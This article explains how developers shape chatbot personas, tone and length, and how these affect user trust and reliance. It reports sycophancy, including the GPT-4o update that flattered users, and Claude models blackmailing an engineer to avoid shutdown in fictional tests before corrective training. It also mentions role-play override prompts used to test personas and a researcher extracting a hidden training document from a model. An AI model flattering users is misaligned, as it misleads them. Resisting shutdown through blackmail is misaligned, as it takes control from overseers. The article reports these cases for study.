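# Model personas and response style: how developers set a chatbot's tone and length, and how this affects users' trust

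## What persona, response style, trust and reliance mean

A chatbot's persona is the stable character it presents in conversation, including its manner, apparent attitudes and treatment of the user. Response style is the tone, length, directness and formatting of its answers, as distinct from their content. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and similar products shape both, though some of a chatbot's manner is an unintended side effect of training. According to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), millions of people now use warm, friendly models for advice, therapy and companionship. These users often cannot check an answer themselves, so they judge it partly by its manner. The question is whether a given style leads them to rely on a model about as much as its accuracy justifies.

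### How a language model becomes an assistant

Developers begin with pre-training, in which a neural network learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The resulting base model does little except continue text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Such a model has no single manner. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

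Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. It usually starts with fine-tuning on example answers, where the developer shows the model prompts paired with good replies. The model, still predicting the next piece of text, learns to reply.

The next stage is training on preferences. People or other models pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. The assistant then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. There is usually a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern, used about 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.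 Current recipes use many more rounds and add a newer kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same order of steps for ChatGPT, with several weighted reward signals, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them.

The last step, writing a system prompt, involves no training. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation, normally hidden from the user. In Lambert's example, the developer tells the model that it is a friendly chatbot who always answers like a pirate. Developers can rewrite these instructions in minutes, which is why OpenAI changed them first when an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model turned out to flatter people.

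A developer can set tone and length at every step after pre-training. In fine-tuning, the model copies the style of its examples, so curt examples produce a curt assistant. The preference stage probably matters most. Lambert describes it as largely a matter of style, but not only style, because the same training also raises scores on tests of ability. Character training, which is post-training aimed at the model's persona rather than its skills, uses the same tools. Some companies first describe the character they want in published specifications. After training, developers can adjust the style further with a system prompt, and users can ask for a different style.

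Answer length can also change without anyone choosing it. Lambert notes that longer answers can seem more thorough to a person who is judging quickly, and a model trained on the average of many such judgements becomes wordier. Length bias is the tendency of judges, human or automatic, to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. Style control corrects for this bias statistically, by estimating how good a model's answers are with length and formatting held equal.

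### One answer in three styles

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can eat cooked rice that sat on the counter overnight and still smells fine. The three invented answers below give the same advice for the same reasons.

| Style | Answer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and long | Oh, that's so annoying, and it happens to everyone who cooks! You were smart to check before eating it. Sadly, this batch does need to go in the bin. Bacteria can grow in cooked rice when it sits at room temperature overnight, and they can leave behind a toxin. I know it smells perfectly fine, but the toxin has no smell, and even a really thorough reheating won't destroy it. I'm sorry about your dinner! A fresh pot will be ready before you know it. | 85 |
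| Neutral | You should throw the rice away. Bacteria can grow in cooked rice at room temperature and produce a toxin. The toxin has no smell, so the rice can seem fine, and reheating does not destroy it. | 36 |
| Short and direct | No, throw it out. Rice left out overnight can grow bacteria whose toxin has no smell and survives reheating. | 19 |

Directness means stating an answer or a disagreement early and without softening it. The shortest version opens with its verdict, while the warm one puts two sentences of sympathy and praise first. A reply can also be both warm and direct, such as "No, throw it out, and I'm sorry about your dinner." Anthropic hopes its Claude models will have both traits, according to the constitution it published for them in January 2026.

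Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. Warmth therefore depends partly on the reader. One person may see exclamation marks as kind, while another sees them as a sales technique. Measuring warmth means measuring either someone's impression or the word patterns that tend to produce it.

Succinctness is saying what the user needs in few words, which doesn't always mean giving the shortest answer. "No, throw it out" on its own would be shorter, but a reader who thinks that ten minutes in a hot pan makes the rice safe might well eat it. The nineteen-word answer is succinct because it prevents that mistake.

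None of the three answers is sycophantic. Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating the user when the facts or the user's interests do not support it. Telling the person that they were smart to check is praise, but it is deserved. A sycophantic answer would say that they know their own kitchen best and that rice that smells fine only needs a good reheat. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. One model corrects the belief, while another offers sympathy and tells the user that they are right. Agreeing that the Earth is flat changes the content of the answer, not only its style.

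A persona appears in what stays the same across many conversations, so a single answer shows a style but only hints at a persona. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It wants Claude's character to remain stable while the tone adapts, becoming more playful in casual conversation and more precise in technical discussion. OpenAI's guide for developers instead defines a personality as the style and tone a model uses when responding, which is closer to response style. One of the guide's sample personalities also includes an instruction not to agree with claims that conflict with the evidence, so a setting described as style can also affect content.

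Every product has a default style. If a developer writes no system prompt, the model still answers at some length and in some tone, which it learned from its training examples and from which answers its reward model scored higher. Anthropic says of shaping Claude's personality that "even inaction is a kind of action". The neutral answer about the rice is also a choice, and a person upset about a spoiled dinner could find it cold.

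### Warmth and competence

The definition of warmth comes from the stereotype content model in social psychology, which describes how people judge whether someone means well and whether that person can act on those intentions. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) calls these judgements warmth and competence, and notes that warmth tends to matter more in interactions between people.

Later work applies the same two dimensions, warmth and competence, to machines. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) tested descriptions of a conversational agent and chose one for each combination of high and low. A "trained professional travel assistant" rated high on both and an "inexperienced teenager" low on both. A "shrewd travel executive" seemed competent but cold, and a "toddler" seemed warm but not competent.

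Researchers usually measure warmth and competence by questionnaire. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, respondents rate how well certain words describe a robot, including "friendly", "well-intentioned" and "sincere" for warmth and "capable", "intelligent" and "skilful" for competence. The original warmth scale also included "trustworthy", which the researchers removed because they wanted to measure trustworthiness separately. Not all researchers do this, and when a warmth score includes trustworthiness, some of its correlation with trust arises because the two measures overlap.

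Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, had 400 US residents play a game for small sums of money rather than relying on questionnaires alone. Each participant had ten tokens and could send any number of them to another player, who received three times that amount and could return any amount of it. A short description presented the other player as a human or an AI agent, as warm (a partner who "wants what's best for you") or cold (an opponent out for themselves), and as skilled or unskilled. Participants sent an average of 6.32 tokens to warm AI players and 3.47 to cold ones, a larger difference than for human players, to whom they sent 6.31 and 4.85. Skill mattered less than warmth. Averaged over humans and AI, participants sent 4.89 tokens to unskilled players and 5.56 to skilled ones.

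The experiment is good evidence that perceived intent matters when people deal with AI, but much weaker evidence that friendly wording does. The participants never talked with an AI agent. "Warmth" here was a statement about the other player's goals, and it is ordinary prudence to send less to a declared opponent.

The wider literature is also mixed. Samson and Zaleskiewicz cite a meta-analysis of human-robot studies in which traits related to competence had the largest effect on trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) concludes from other studies that warmth influences trust more than competence does, but that it affects reliance subtly and indirectly, making people slightly more likely to accept the AI's answer when they are very unsure. *From tools to thieves* (2025) cites earlier work to claim, without those qualifications, that people rely more on AI they perceive as warm.

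### Trust, reliance and a worked example

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a model's answers are dependable, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting an answer or acting on it. The two do not always go together. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may have to rely on a system they do not much trust, and may highly trust one merely because it agrees with them.

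Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Earlier researchers on automation called these misuse and disuse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that overreliance is typically unintentional and that reliance does not increase linearly with trust.

To compute both, suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a user decides whether to accept each answer.

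| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Assistant is wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The user rejected 4 of the 80 right answers, so underreliance is 5%, and accepted 15 of the 20 wrong ones, so overreliance is 75%. A single summary figure misleads here because the two rates have different denominators. The user made the correct decision 81 times, accepting 76 right answers and rejecting 5 wrong ones, which is only one more than if they had accepted every answer unread.

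Suppose the developer then gives the assistant a warmer manner without changing what its answers assert. The user enjoys the conversations more and rates their trust at 6 on a seven-point scale, up from 5, but accepts the same 76 right answers and the same 15 wrong ones. Underreliance therefore stays at 5% and overreliance at 75%. If the extra trust did change the user's behaviour, they would probably accept more answers of both kinds. They would have little to gain, because they currently reject only 4 right answers, and they could also start accepting the 5 wrong ones they now catch. To reduce both underreliance and overreliance, the user would need help telling right answers from wrong ones.

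Calibration is the match between how confident someone is in answers and how often the answers are right. Of the 91 answers this user accepted, 76 were right, or about 84%. If the user felt 95% sure of them, they were overconfident by about 11 points. Users also need to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who felt 80% sure of each of the hundred answers would be perfectly calibrated overall but wouldn't know which twenty to reject.

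The table also doesn't show why the user accepted the fifteen wrong answers. They may have already held the same mistaken belief, or they may have known the right answer and let the assistant change their mind. An experimenter can distinguish these cases only by recording the user's own answer before showing the assistant's. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies did this.

Overreliance and underreliance also differ in how much harm they do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats overreliance as the more serious error in health care, where acting on an incorrect answer can mean a wrong dose, while caution is usually safe. But underreliance can also be harmful, as when a person ignores correct advice to go to hospital.

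Outside the laboratory these figures are much harder to obtain, because nobody has marked the answers right or wrong. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) work from records of real conversations and can classify only whether a user's next message carries on, asks for support or disputes the answer. A user who carries on may trust the answer completely, or may have checked it in another tab.

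## Developers' own documents: specifications, system prompts and user settings

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document about how their models should behave, covering style as well as safety. OpenAI released its Model Spec as a draft in May 2024 and has revised it many times since. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Both companies also write shorter texts that take effect sooner, such as system prompts, and offer menus where users can pick a tone.

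### Style in the Model Spec, 2024 to March 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) counted tone, personality and response length as parts of model behaviour, and called shaping that behaviour a "still nascent science". One of the draft's ten default behaviours concerned length, "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", but the draft said little about tone beyond a line encouraging fairness and kindness. OpenAI planned to use the document to guide its researchers and the trainers who work on preference training, so even one line could influence which answers a reward model learned to score highly.

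The draft's worked examples are more revealing than its list. In one, a user asks why they get dizzy when they stand up. OpenAI's preferred answer gives the usual cause, explains the drop in blood pressure, mentions dehydration and medication, and suggests seeing a doctor if the symptoms are severe. OpenAI rejected the answer "You have orthostatic hypotension", which is direct and quite possibly right but presents a guess as a diagnosis.

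Another example is harder to defend. A user insists that the Earth is flat after the model has explained that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere. OpenAI preferred the reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model isn't there to persuade anyone. It rejected a reply that called the claim a misconception. The preferred reply drops the correction as soon as the user pushes back, which the user could easily take for a concession, though it is not quite sycophantic because the model never agrees. OpenAI said it especially wanted feedback on this principle.

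The February 2025 version was much longer, at 63 pages according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, which also reported that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described two sections on style. "Be approachable" set a "warm, empathetic, and helpful" default manner, and "Use appropriate style" covered formatting and delivery. Under a separate section on seeking the truth, the model should give critical feedback when appropriate, which users had requested. Writing down the aim of less sycophancy did not prevent the GPT-4o update that flattered people, which OpenAI released ten weeks later.

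OpenAI released more versions of the document in 2025. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) opened with the same three goals as February's: to empower developers and users, prevent serious harm, and protect the company's licence to operate. By then, the style rules included "Be warm", "Be clear and direct", "Be curious" and "Love humanity".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how these rules rank against one another. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm. Everything else is a default, which is the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. The model may adjust tone and style, which are "guideline-level" defaults, in response to implicit cues. Truthfulness and objectivity are "user-level" defaults, which OpenAI says "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and only an explicit instruction can change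 them.

Suppose someone writes in lower case, makes jokes and is plainly excited about a herbal supplement. Under these rules the model may loosen its tone without being asked, but it may not describe the evidence for the supplement more favourably because the user seems keen. If the user asks for a one-sided sales pitch, it can write one. This difference affects reliance because users know to discount a sales pitch they asked for, but not an answer that was slanted to match their enthusiasm without their knowledge.

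OpenAI saw that warmth could conflict with truthfulness. In its March post, it cites a passage instructing the model to be polite but not to tell white lies that could amount to sycophancy. This approach still depends on the model being able to change its tone without changing its claims. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth can reduce accuracy, so a trained model may not keep tone and claims separate, even under a rule that ranks truthfulness above tone.

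The same post restates a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI also promises never to use system messages in its own products to compromise objectivity on purpose. These written promises are useful but would be hard to enforce. OpenAI decides which time on site is beneficial, and it says the commitments go beyond directly measurable behaviour, so an outsider can't confirm them by testing the model. A company can also follow the wording of the promise while rewarding answers that users like, as OpenAI has said it does in training ChatGPT, and that signal alone may favour a pleasing manner.

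### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models must use judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The guidance now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it did so because style should adapt to what people prefer. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, gives the same explanation, citing OpenAI's changelog. Some of the old advice may also have become unnecessary. OpenAI had said in March that its "Be clear and direct"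 guidance once included an instruction to show working before answering a hard calculation, and that newer models learn this habit through reinforcement learning.

The revision keeps the rule on objectivity. According to Newsroom America, the model may argue from one side when a user or developer openly requests it, but a guess about what someone would like to hear does not count as a request. This part of the revision bears most directly on sycophancy. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a warning in the new text that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails when people most need it.

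Warmth has a less obvious successor, but the closest of the five values is care, which OpenAI describes as attending to people's circumstances, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. A model could do all of that in a fairly cool tone. Directness is not among the five values either, although truthfulness about what the model knows and doesn't know covers part of it.

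The revision adds a section on how the model should use past conversations and stored memories to learn a user's preferences, including those about style. KIberblick lists several of its principles. The model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, so someone who asks for a short answer while boarding a train should not keep getting them afterwards. Inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. When asked how it used context, the model should answer fully and correctly. OpenAI also wants users never to have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation.

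That last aim is hard to meet because what people prefer can differ from what serves them. A user who responds well to praise does, in an ordinary sense, prefer it. Under the new arrangement, the model may well become warmer with that user, and the objectivity rule is the main protection against it also becoming more likely to agree with them.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who compared the old and new texts change by change, thinks dropping so much was a mistake. "Love humanity" and "be curious" had been whole sections, and references to kindness also disappeared. Mowshowitz objects to treating these as matters of style and would have given them more authority rather than less. The old ranking supports this objection, because it placed both sections at user level, the same level as truthfulness. Under OpenAI's own scheme of March 2026, that meant they should not shift with implicit cues.

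Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader can learn from them what to do in a difficult case. This is a fair test, because OpenAI had written in March that good examples should bring out difficult conflicts. Mowshowitz still regards the new Spec as similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and calls the old one a solid document.

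*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. This request doesn't answer Mowshowitz's objection. The best defence is probably the one in the changelog, that people differ in how they like to be spoken to and a company has no special claim to decide it for them. But the March post contains a good argument on the other side. OpenAI wanted a text that people could point to when a model's behaviour surprised them, and that would help them tell bugs from intended behaviour. A user who finds ChatGPT gushing or long-winded now has much less text to point to.

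### What Anthropic and Google ask for

Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's "principles and rules of action". He thinks the October revision widened the gap. Anthropic's best-known phrase on tone is that Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people hold each other. Many people think it kind to say they love a gift they dislike, but Anthropic tells Claude to avoid even that sort of lie. Claude can still be warm by choosing what to emphasise and phrasing it with compassion.

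The constitution is also unusually specific about reliance. Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter users, and not to try to increase engagement or dependence for its own sake. It wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good. Some reliance is acceptable, provided the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply supply it, but Claude should act differently if the person has said they want to improve their skills. Claude can also give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

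Appropriate reliance here means something different from what it meant in the previous section's worked example, which considered only whether the user accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. A person could accept only correct answers and still depend on a chatbot in a way they would regret. Anthropic's test covers that case, although that kind of dependence is much harder to measure.

Google has described its aims more briefly. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it promised answers that were "smart, concise and direct", and that traded "cliché and flattery for genuine insight". Google added in its developer guide that the model was less wordy by default, and that anyone who wanted a chattier persona would have to ask for one in the prompt. A launch announcement is advertising, so it is weaker evidence of intent than a text that a company uses in training. Still, all three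 companies say they are against flattery, so this aim gives users little basis for choosing between them.

### System prompts and release notes

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps and keeps the old ones online, so readers can track how one kind of instruction has changed.

| Prompt | On praise and tone | On lists and length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, July 2024 | No filler such as "Certainly!" or "Absolutely!" | Thorough answers to complex questions, concise answers to simple ones |
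| Claude 4, May 2025 | "It skips the flattery and responds directly." | No bullet points in reports or explanations unless the user asks for a list |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | "Claude uses a warm tone", but is still willing to push back | "the minimum formatting appropriate" for a clear and readable answer |

In 2024, Anthropic used Claude's system prompt to restrict individual words. By May 2025 it was targeting a habit instead, and told Claude never to open by calling a question good, fascinating or profound. The November 2025 prompt describes a general attitude, and covers warmth and disagreement in the same passage.

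Such lines are also evidence of how the model behaved. A developer has little reason to forbid "Certainly!" unless the model keeps using it, so a prohibition in a system prompt is often a sign of a habit that remained after training. The system prompt shows where the model was then falling short of the ideal in the company's constitution, but not how often it did so or whether the instruction worked.

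OpenAI's *Model release notes* record an update on 22 January 2026 to the "personality system prompt" of GPT-5.2 Instant. The update made the default personality more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant to produce "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". Both notes describe the direction of a change but not its size. A user who noticed that ChatGPT sounded different in late January could learn from the notes that the change was deliberate.

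### Controls for users and developers

ChatGPT users can also choose a style. By the end of 2025 OpenAI offered a default and seven presets: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. It had expanded the range after users complained that year, first about flattery and then about coldness. Separate controls, called Characteristics, let users ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Users can therefore adjust individually the traits that a preset combines. For example, they can ask for more warmth and fewer emoji, or keep the default tone and get rid of the bullet points.

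A setting of this kind is an explicit instruction about style and does not permit the model to change the facts it gives. Under OpenAI's rules, a user who turns up warmth has asked only for a kinder manner. Whether a model responds this narrowly has to be tested by experiment.

Developers who build their own products on OpenAI's models have another control, the verbosity parameter, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. It can be set to low, medium (the default) or high. In one OpenAI demonstration, a request for a poem about a boy and his first dog produced 560 tokens at low, 849 at medium and 1,288 at high (a token is a word or part of a word). The parameter influences length without setting a limit, so if the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay, the model should write five paragraphs at any setting.

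Suppose someone asks whether to take a job that pays 10% more but adds 40 minutes to the commute each way. The two invented answers below show how a chatbot might reply at low and high verbosity.

| Verbosity | Answer |
|---|---|
| Low | Probably not. You'd travel 6 hours 40 minutes more a week, which adds about 17% to a 40-hour week for 10% more pay. |
| High | On these numbers, probably not. An extra 40 minutes each way comes to 6 hours 40 minutes over five days. On top of a 40-hour week, that is about 17% more of your time for 10% more pay, before you count fares or fuel. The answer could change if you can work from home. With two days a week at home, the extra travel drops to at most 4 hours, or 10%, which is no more than the raise. It could also change if the new job leads somewhere that your current one doesn't. |

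The answer at the low setting is accurate and easy to use, but it leaves out the condition that could reverse the advice. Adding "unless you can work from home two days a week" would have fixed this and still kept the answer less than half as long as the other. The parameter controls length, but whether an answer is succinct depends on what the model leaves out.

A ChatGPT user who picks the Efficient preset knows they have asked for brevity and can ask a follow-up question if an answer seems thin. Someone using a bank's or an airline's chatbot normally doesn't know that a developer set verbosity to low, so if an answer leaves out a condition, they may reasonably assume that none applies.

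### Checking models against the documents

Documents like these are good evidence of what a company intends, or at least of what it is willing to be held to, but poor evidence of how its models behave. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI writes that the Model Spec is not a claim that its models already behave this way perfectly, and that the document usually aims up to three months ahead. It repeated in October that production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

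OpenAI gives several reasons why the behaviour users see can differ from its Model Spec. Training may lag behind a new version of the text. It can also accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can never cover every situation. A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new setting. Memory, custom instructions and monitoring also affect what users see, but they are parts of the product, and the Spec describes only the model.

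To measure the gap, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals alongside the March post, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a few examples each. OpenAI charted compliance for successive models, section by section, and concluded that the improvement was real and broad, though it acknowledged that a small part of the gain came from judging older models by newer rules. It had reported similar progress, with the same caveat, in February 2025 using an earlier set of prompts.

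The company wrote both the rules and the tests, although it has published them. Tests with a few examples per assertion can reveal a rule that a model routinely breaks, but they will probably miss a fault that appears in one conversation in a thousand. Most of the style guidance was removed from the document in October, so any test suite built on it can check less about a model's tone and length.

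Outside researchers have run broader audits. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an automated one that compares a developer's written specification, its model's answers, and the verdicts on those answers from the developer's own model, acting as judge. A program splits the specification into statements, generates prompts to test each one, and passes the replies to the judge. The audit covered 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements. The gaps in consistency reached 20%.

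One of its examples concerns tone. OpenAI's Spec at the time called for rational optimism, and GPT-4.1 broke this rule by giving the user unrealistic guarantees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the same task, offered balanced encouragement. Both responses were supportive, but GPT-4.1's guarantees gave the user a false reason for confidence. Here a rule about manner also partly served as a rule about truth, which is roughly why Mowshowitz worried when OpenAI retired so many rules about manner.

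Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for weaknesses in the specifications. They generated more than 300,000 prompts that forced a model to choose between two reasonable values, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' responses differed significantly in over 70,000 cases. The researchers reasoned that when capable models respond very differently to the same prompt, the written guidance for that case is probably unclear or contradictory.

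They tested this idea on five OpenAI models and the Model Spec. All five models broke the Spec together 5 to 13 times as often in high-disagreement scenarios as in low-disagreement ones. Because the prompts were designed to be difficult, the figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter violations. But they do suggest that many violations occur where principles conflict, and chatbots face the conflict between kindness and candor every day.

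Zhang and colleagues used three leading models to judge whether answers complied with the Spec. The judges agreed only moderately, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement came from wording in the Spec that the judges interpreted differently. Models from different developers also favoured different values when values conflicted. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while Gemini models gave more weight to emotional depth.

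## How a persona is trained into a model

A written specification has no effect on a model until the developer turns it into training data. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) is an early public account of how the company did this for Claude 3, its first model to undergo character training.

### Anthropic's procedure in 2024

Anthropic adapted Constitutional AI, a method it already used, in which a model instead of human raters compares answers against written principles. The procedure had five steps.

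1. Researchers listed traits, written in the first person. One was "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear".
2. Claude wrote messages that a user might send and that had some bearing on a trait.
3. With the traits in view, Claude wrote several answers to each message.
4. Claude ranked its own answers by how well they fitted its character.
5. Anthropic trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on the rankings and used it to train Claude.

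For the trait above, Claude might write a message from someone who has finished a first novel and hopes to hear that it is ready for publishers. One answer congratulates them and suggests agents, while another praises the dialogue but says the middle third drags. Claude should rank the second answer higher. After enough comparisons like this, the model should favour such answers even without the list of traits.

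Because Claude wrote the prompts, answered them and graded its own answers, it could misread a trait at every step without anyone noticing. Anthropic guarded against this manually, with researchers "closely checking how each trait changes the model's behavior".

One trait began "I want to have a warm relationship with the humans I interact with", then added that people should understand that Claude is an AI and cannot form lasting feelings for them. Anthropic decided against training Claude to adopt the views of whoever it was talking to, which it called pandering. Many users found Claude 3 more engaging than earlier models, and Anthropic thought character training might be part of the reason. It said that making Claude engaging had not been the main goal, and that too strong a desire to be engaging would be a bad trait. It did not say how many traits it used or publish scores from before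 and after the training.

### What Anthropic has disclosed since

In late 2025, Claude models began describing a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced, and a researcher extracted long passages of it from a model. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, then confirmed that the document was real and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce text it is shown (Willison, 2025). Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026 and said it used the text at several stages of training. Claude uses the constitution to generate training material, including documents about it, conversations, model answers and rankings of answers, so the ranking step of 2024 is now one method among several.

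Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. One remedy was to train the models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, both of which resembled ordinary pre-training material. Many of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail and showed a character setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

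Another remedy was to train the model on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted an answer, reread it next to the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote it. Claude Sonnet 4 originally misbehaved in 22% of a set of tests. Training it on the first drafts reduced this only to 19%, while training it on the rewritten answers instead reduced it to about 1%.

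Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. But the tests measured how models behave under pressure, and Anthropic's accounts contain no comparable figures for warmth, directness or length. Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model may describe different beliefs when asked about "Claude" than when asked about "you", so a model can evidently learn facts about a character without fully adopting it.

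### An open version of the method

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gave researchers outside the companies a version of character training they could inspect, with its code, data and trained models. The team trained three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to adopt each of 11 personas. These included sarcastic, poetic, loving and sycophantic assistants, a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths for humanity's good, and a deliberately malicious one.

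The researchers first wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. The humorous persona, for instance, is "not afraid to gently tease".

The next stage was distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a more capable one. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and the small model answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then trained the small model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers and needs no separate reward model. This made the small model more likely to produce the teacher's answers and less likely to produce its own earlier ones.

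In the last stage, which the team called introspection, the partly trained model generated more training data about its own character. It wrote 10,000 reflections, such as a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The Llama model with the nonchalant persona, for example, wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The team fine-tuned the model on this material to teach it details that the constitution had left out.

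When a user asks where to buy steroids, the original Llama says only that it can't help. The sarcastic version jokes that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the loving version gently suggests healthier approaches. All three refuse, so the training changed the style of the answer but not the decision to refuse.

Maiya and colleagues then tried to break each persona. They gave the models 500 prompts and added one of eight instructions, such as telling them to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves. They used a separate classifier to identify the persona from the answer. When the persona came only from a system prompt, the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained personas were the easiest to recognise on average.

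In another test, the original model gave an ordinary first answer, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second answer. The table gives the classifier's F1 score for the second answer, where 1 means it identified every persona correctly. The last row comes from a separate comparison with personas set by system prompt.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
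| F1 after distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| How often a judge found the trained persona more coherent than the prompted one | 89% | 93% | 57% |

Introspection clearly helped all three models stay in character. The coherence results are less convincing. Gemma's 57% is close to an even split, and the judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also been the teacher and may have favored prose that resembled its own. The paper acknowledges that using models as judges risks circularity and suggests that human raters repeat the work. "Tell me more" also tests only the second turn of a conversation, and many real conversations are far longer.

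The paper reports little or no loss of ability on five standard benchmarks, except with the malicious persona. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with the loving persona and to 47.9 with the flourishing one. Gemma's score rose slightly with both.

### Finding a trait inside a model

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to locate a trait inside a model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Lambert explains how to find the pattern in them that corresponds to a trait. A developer writes some system prompts that bring out the trait and others that suppress it, and the model answers questions under both. The developer averages the activations at one layer over each set of answers, then subtracts one average from the other:

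**v = ā₊ − ā₋**

Here ā₊ is the average activation for answers that show the trait, ā₋ is the average for answers that suppress it, and v is the persona vector.

Suppose a layer produced two numbers instead of thousands. Two flattering answers have activations of (4, 5) and (6, 3), which average (5, 4). Two plain answers have (1, 1) and (3, −1), which average (2, 0). The vector for flattery is therefore (5, 4) − (2, 0) = (3, 4), and its length is 5.

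To monitor a new answer, the developer measures how far its activation extends in this direction. They multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the vector, add the results and divide by the vector's length. The average flattering answer scores (5×3 + 4×4) ÷ 5 = 6.2, and the average plain one scores (2×3 + 0×4) ÷ 5 = 1.2. A new answer at (3, 3) scores 4.2, which is 60% of the way from plain to flattering.

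To shift the trait, the developer adds a multiple of the vector while the model is writing:

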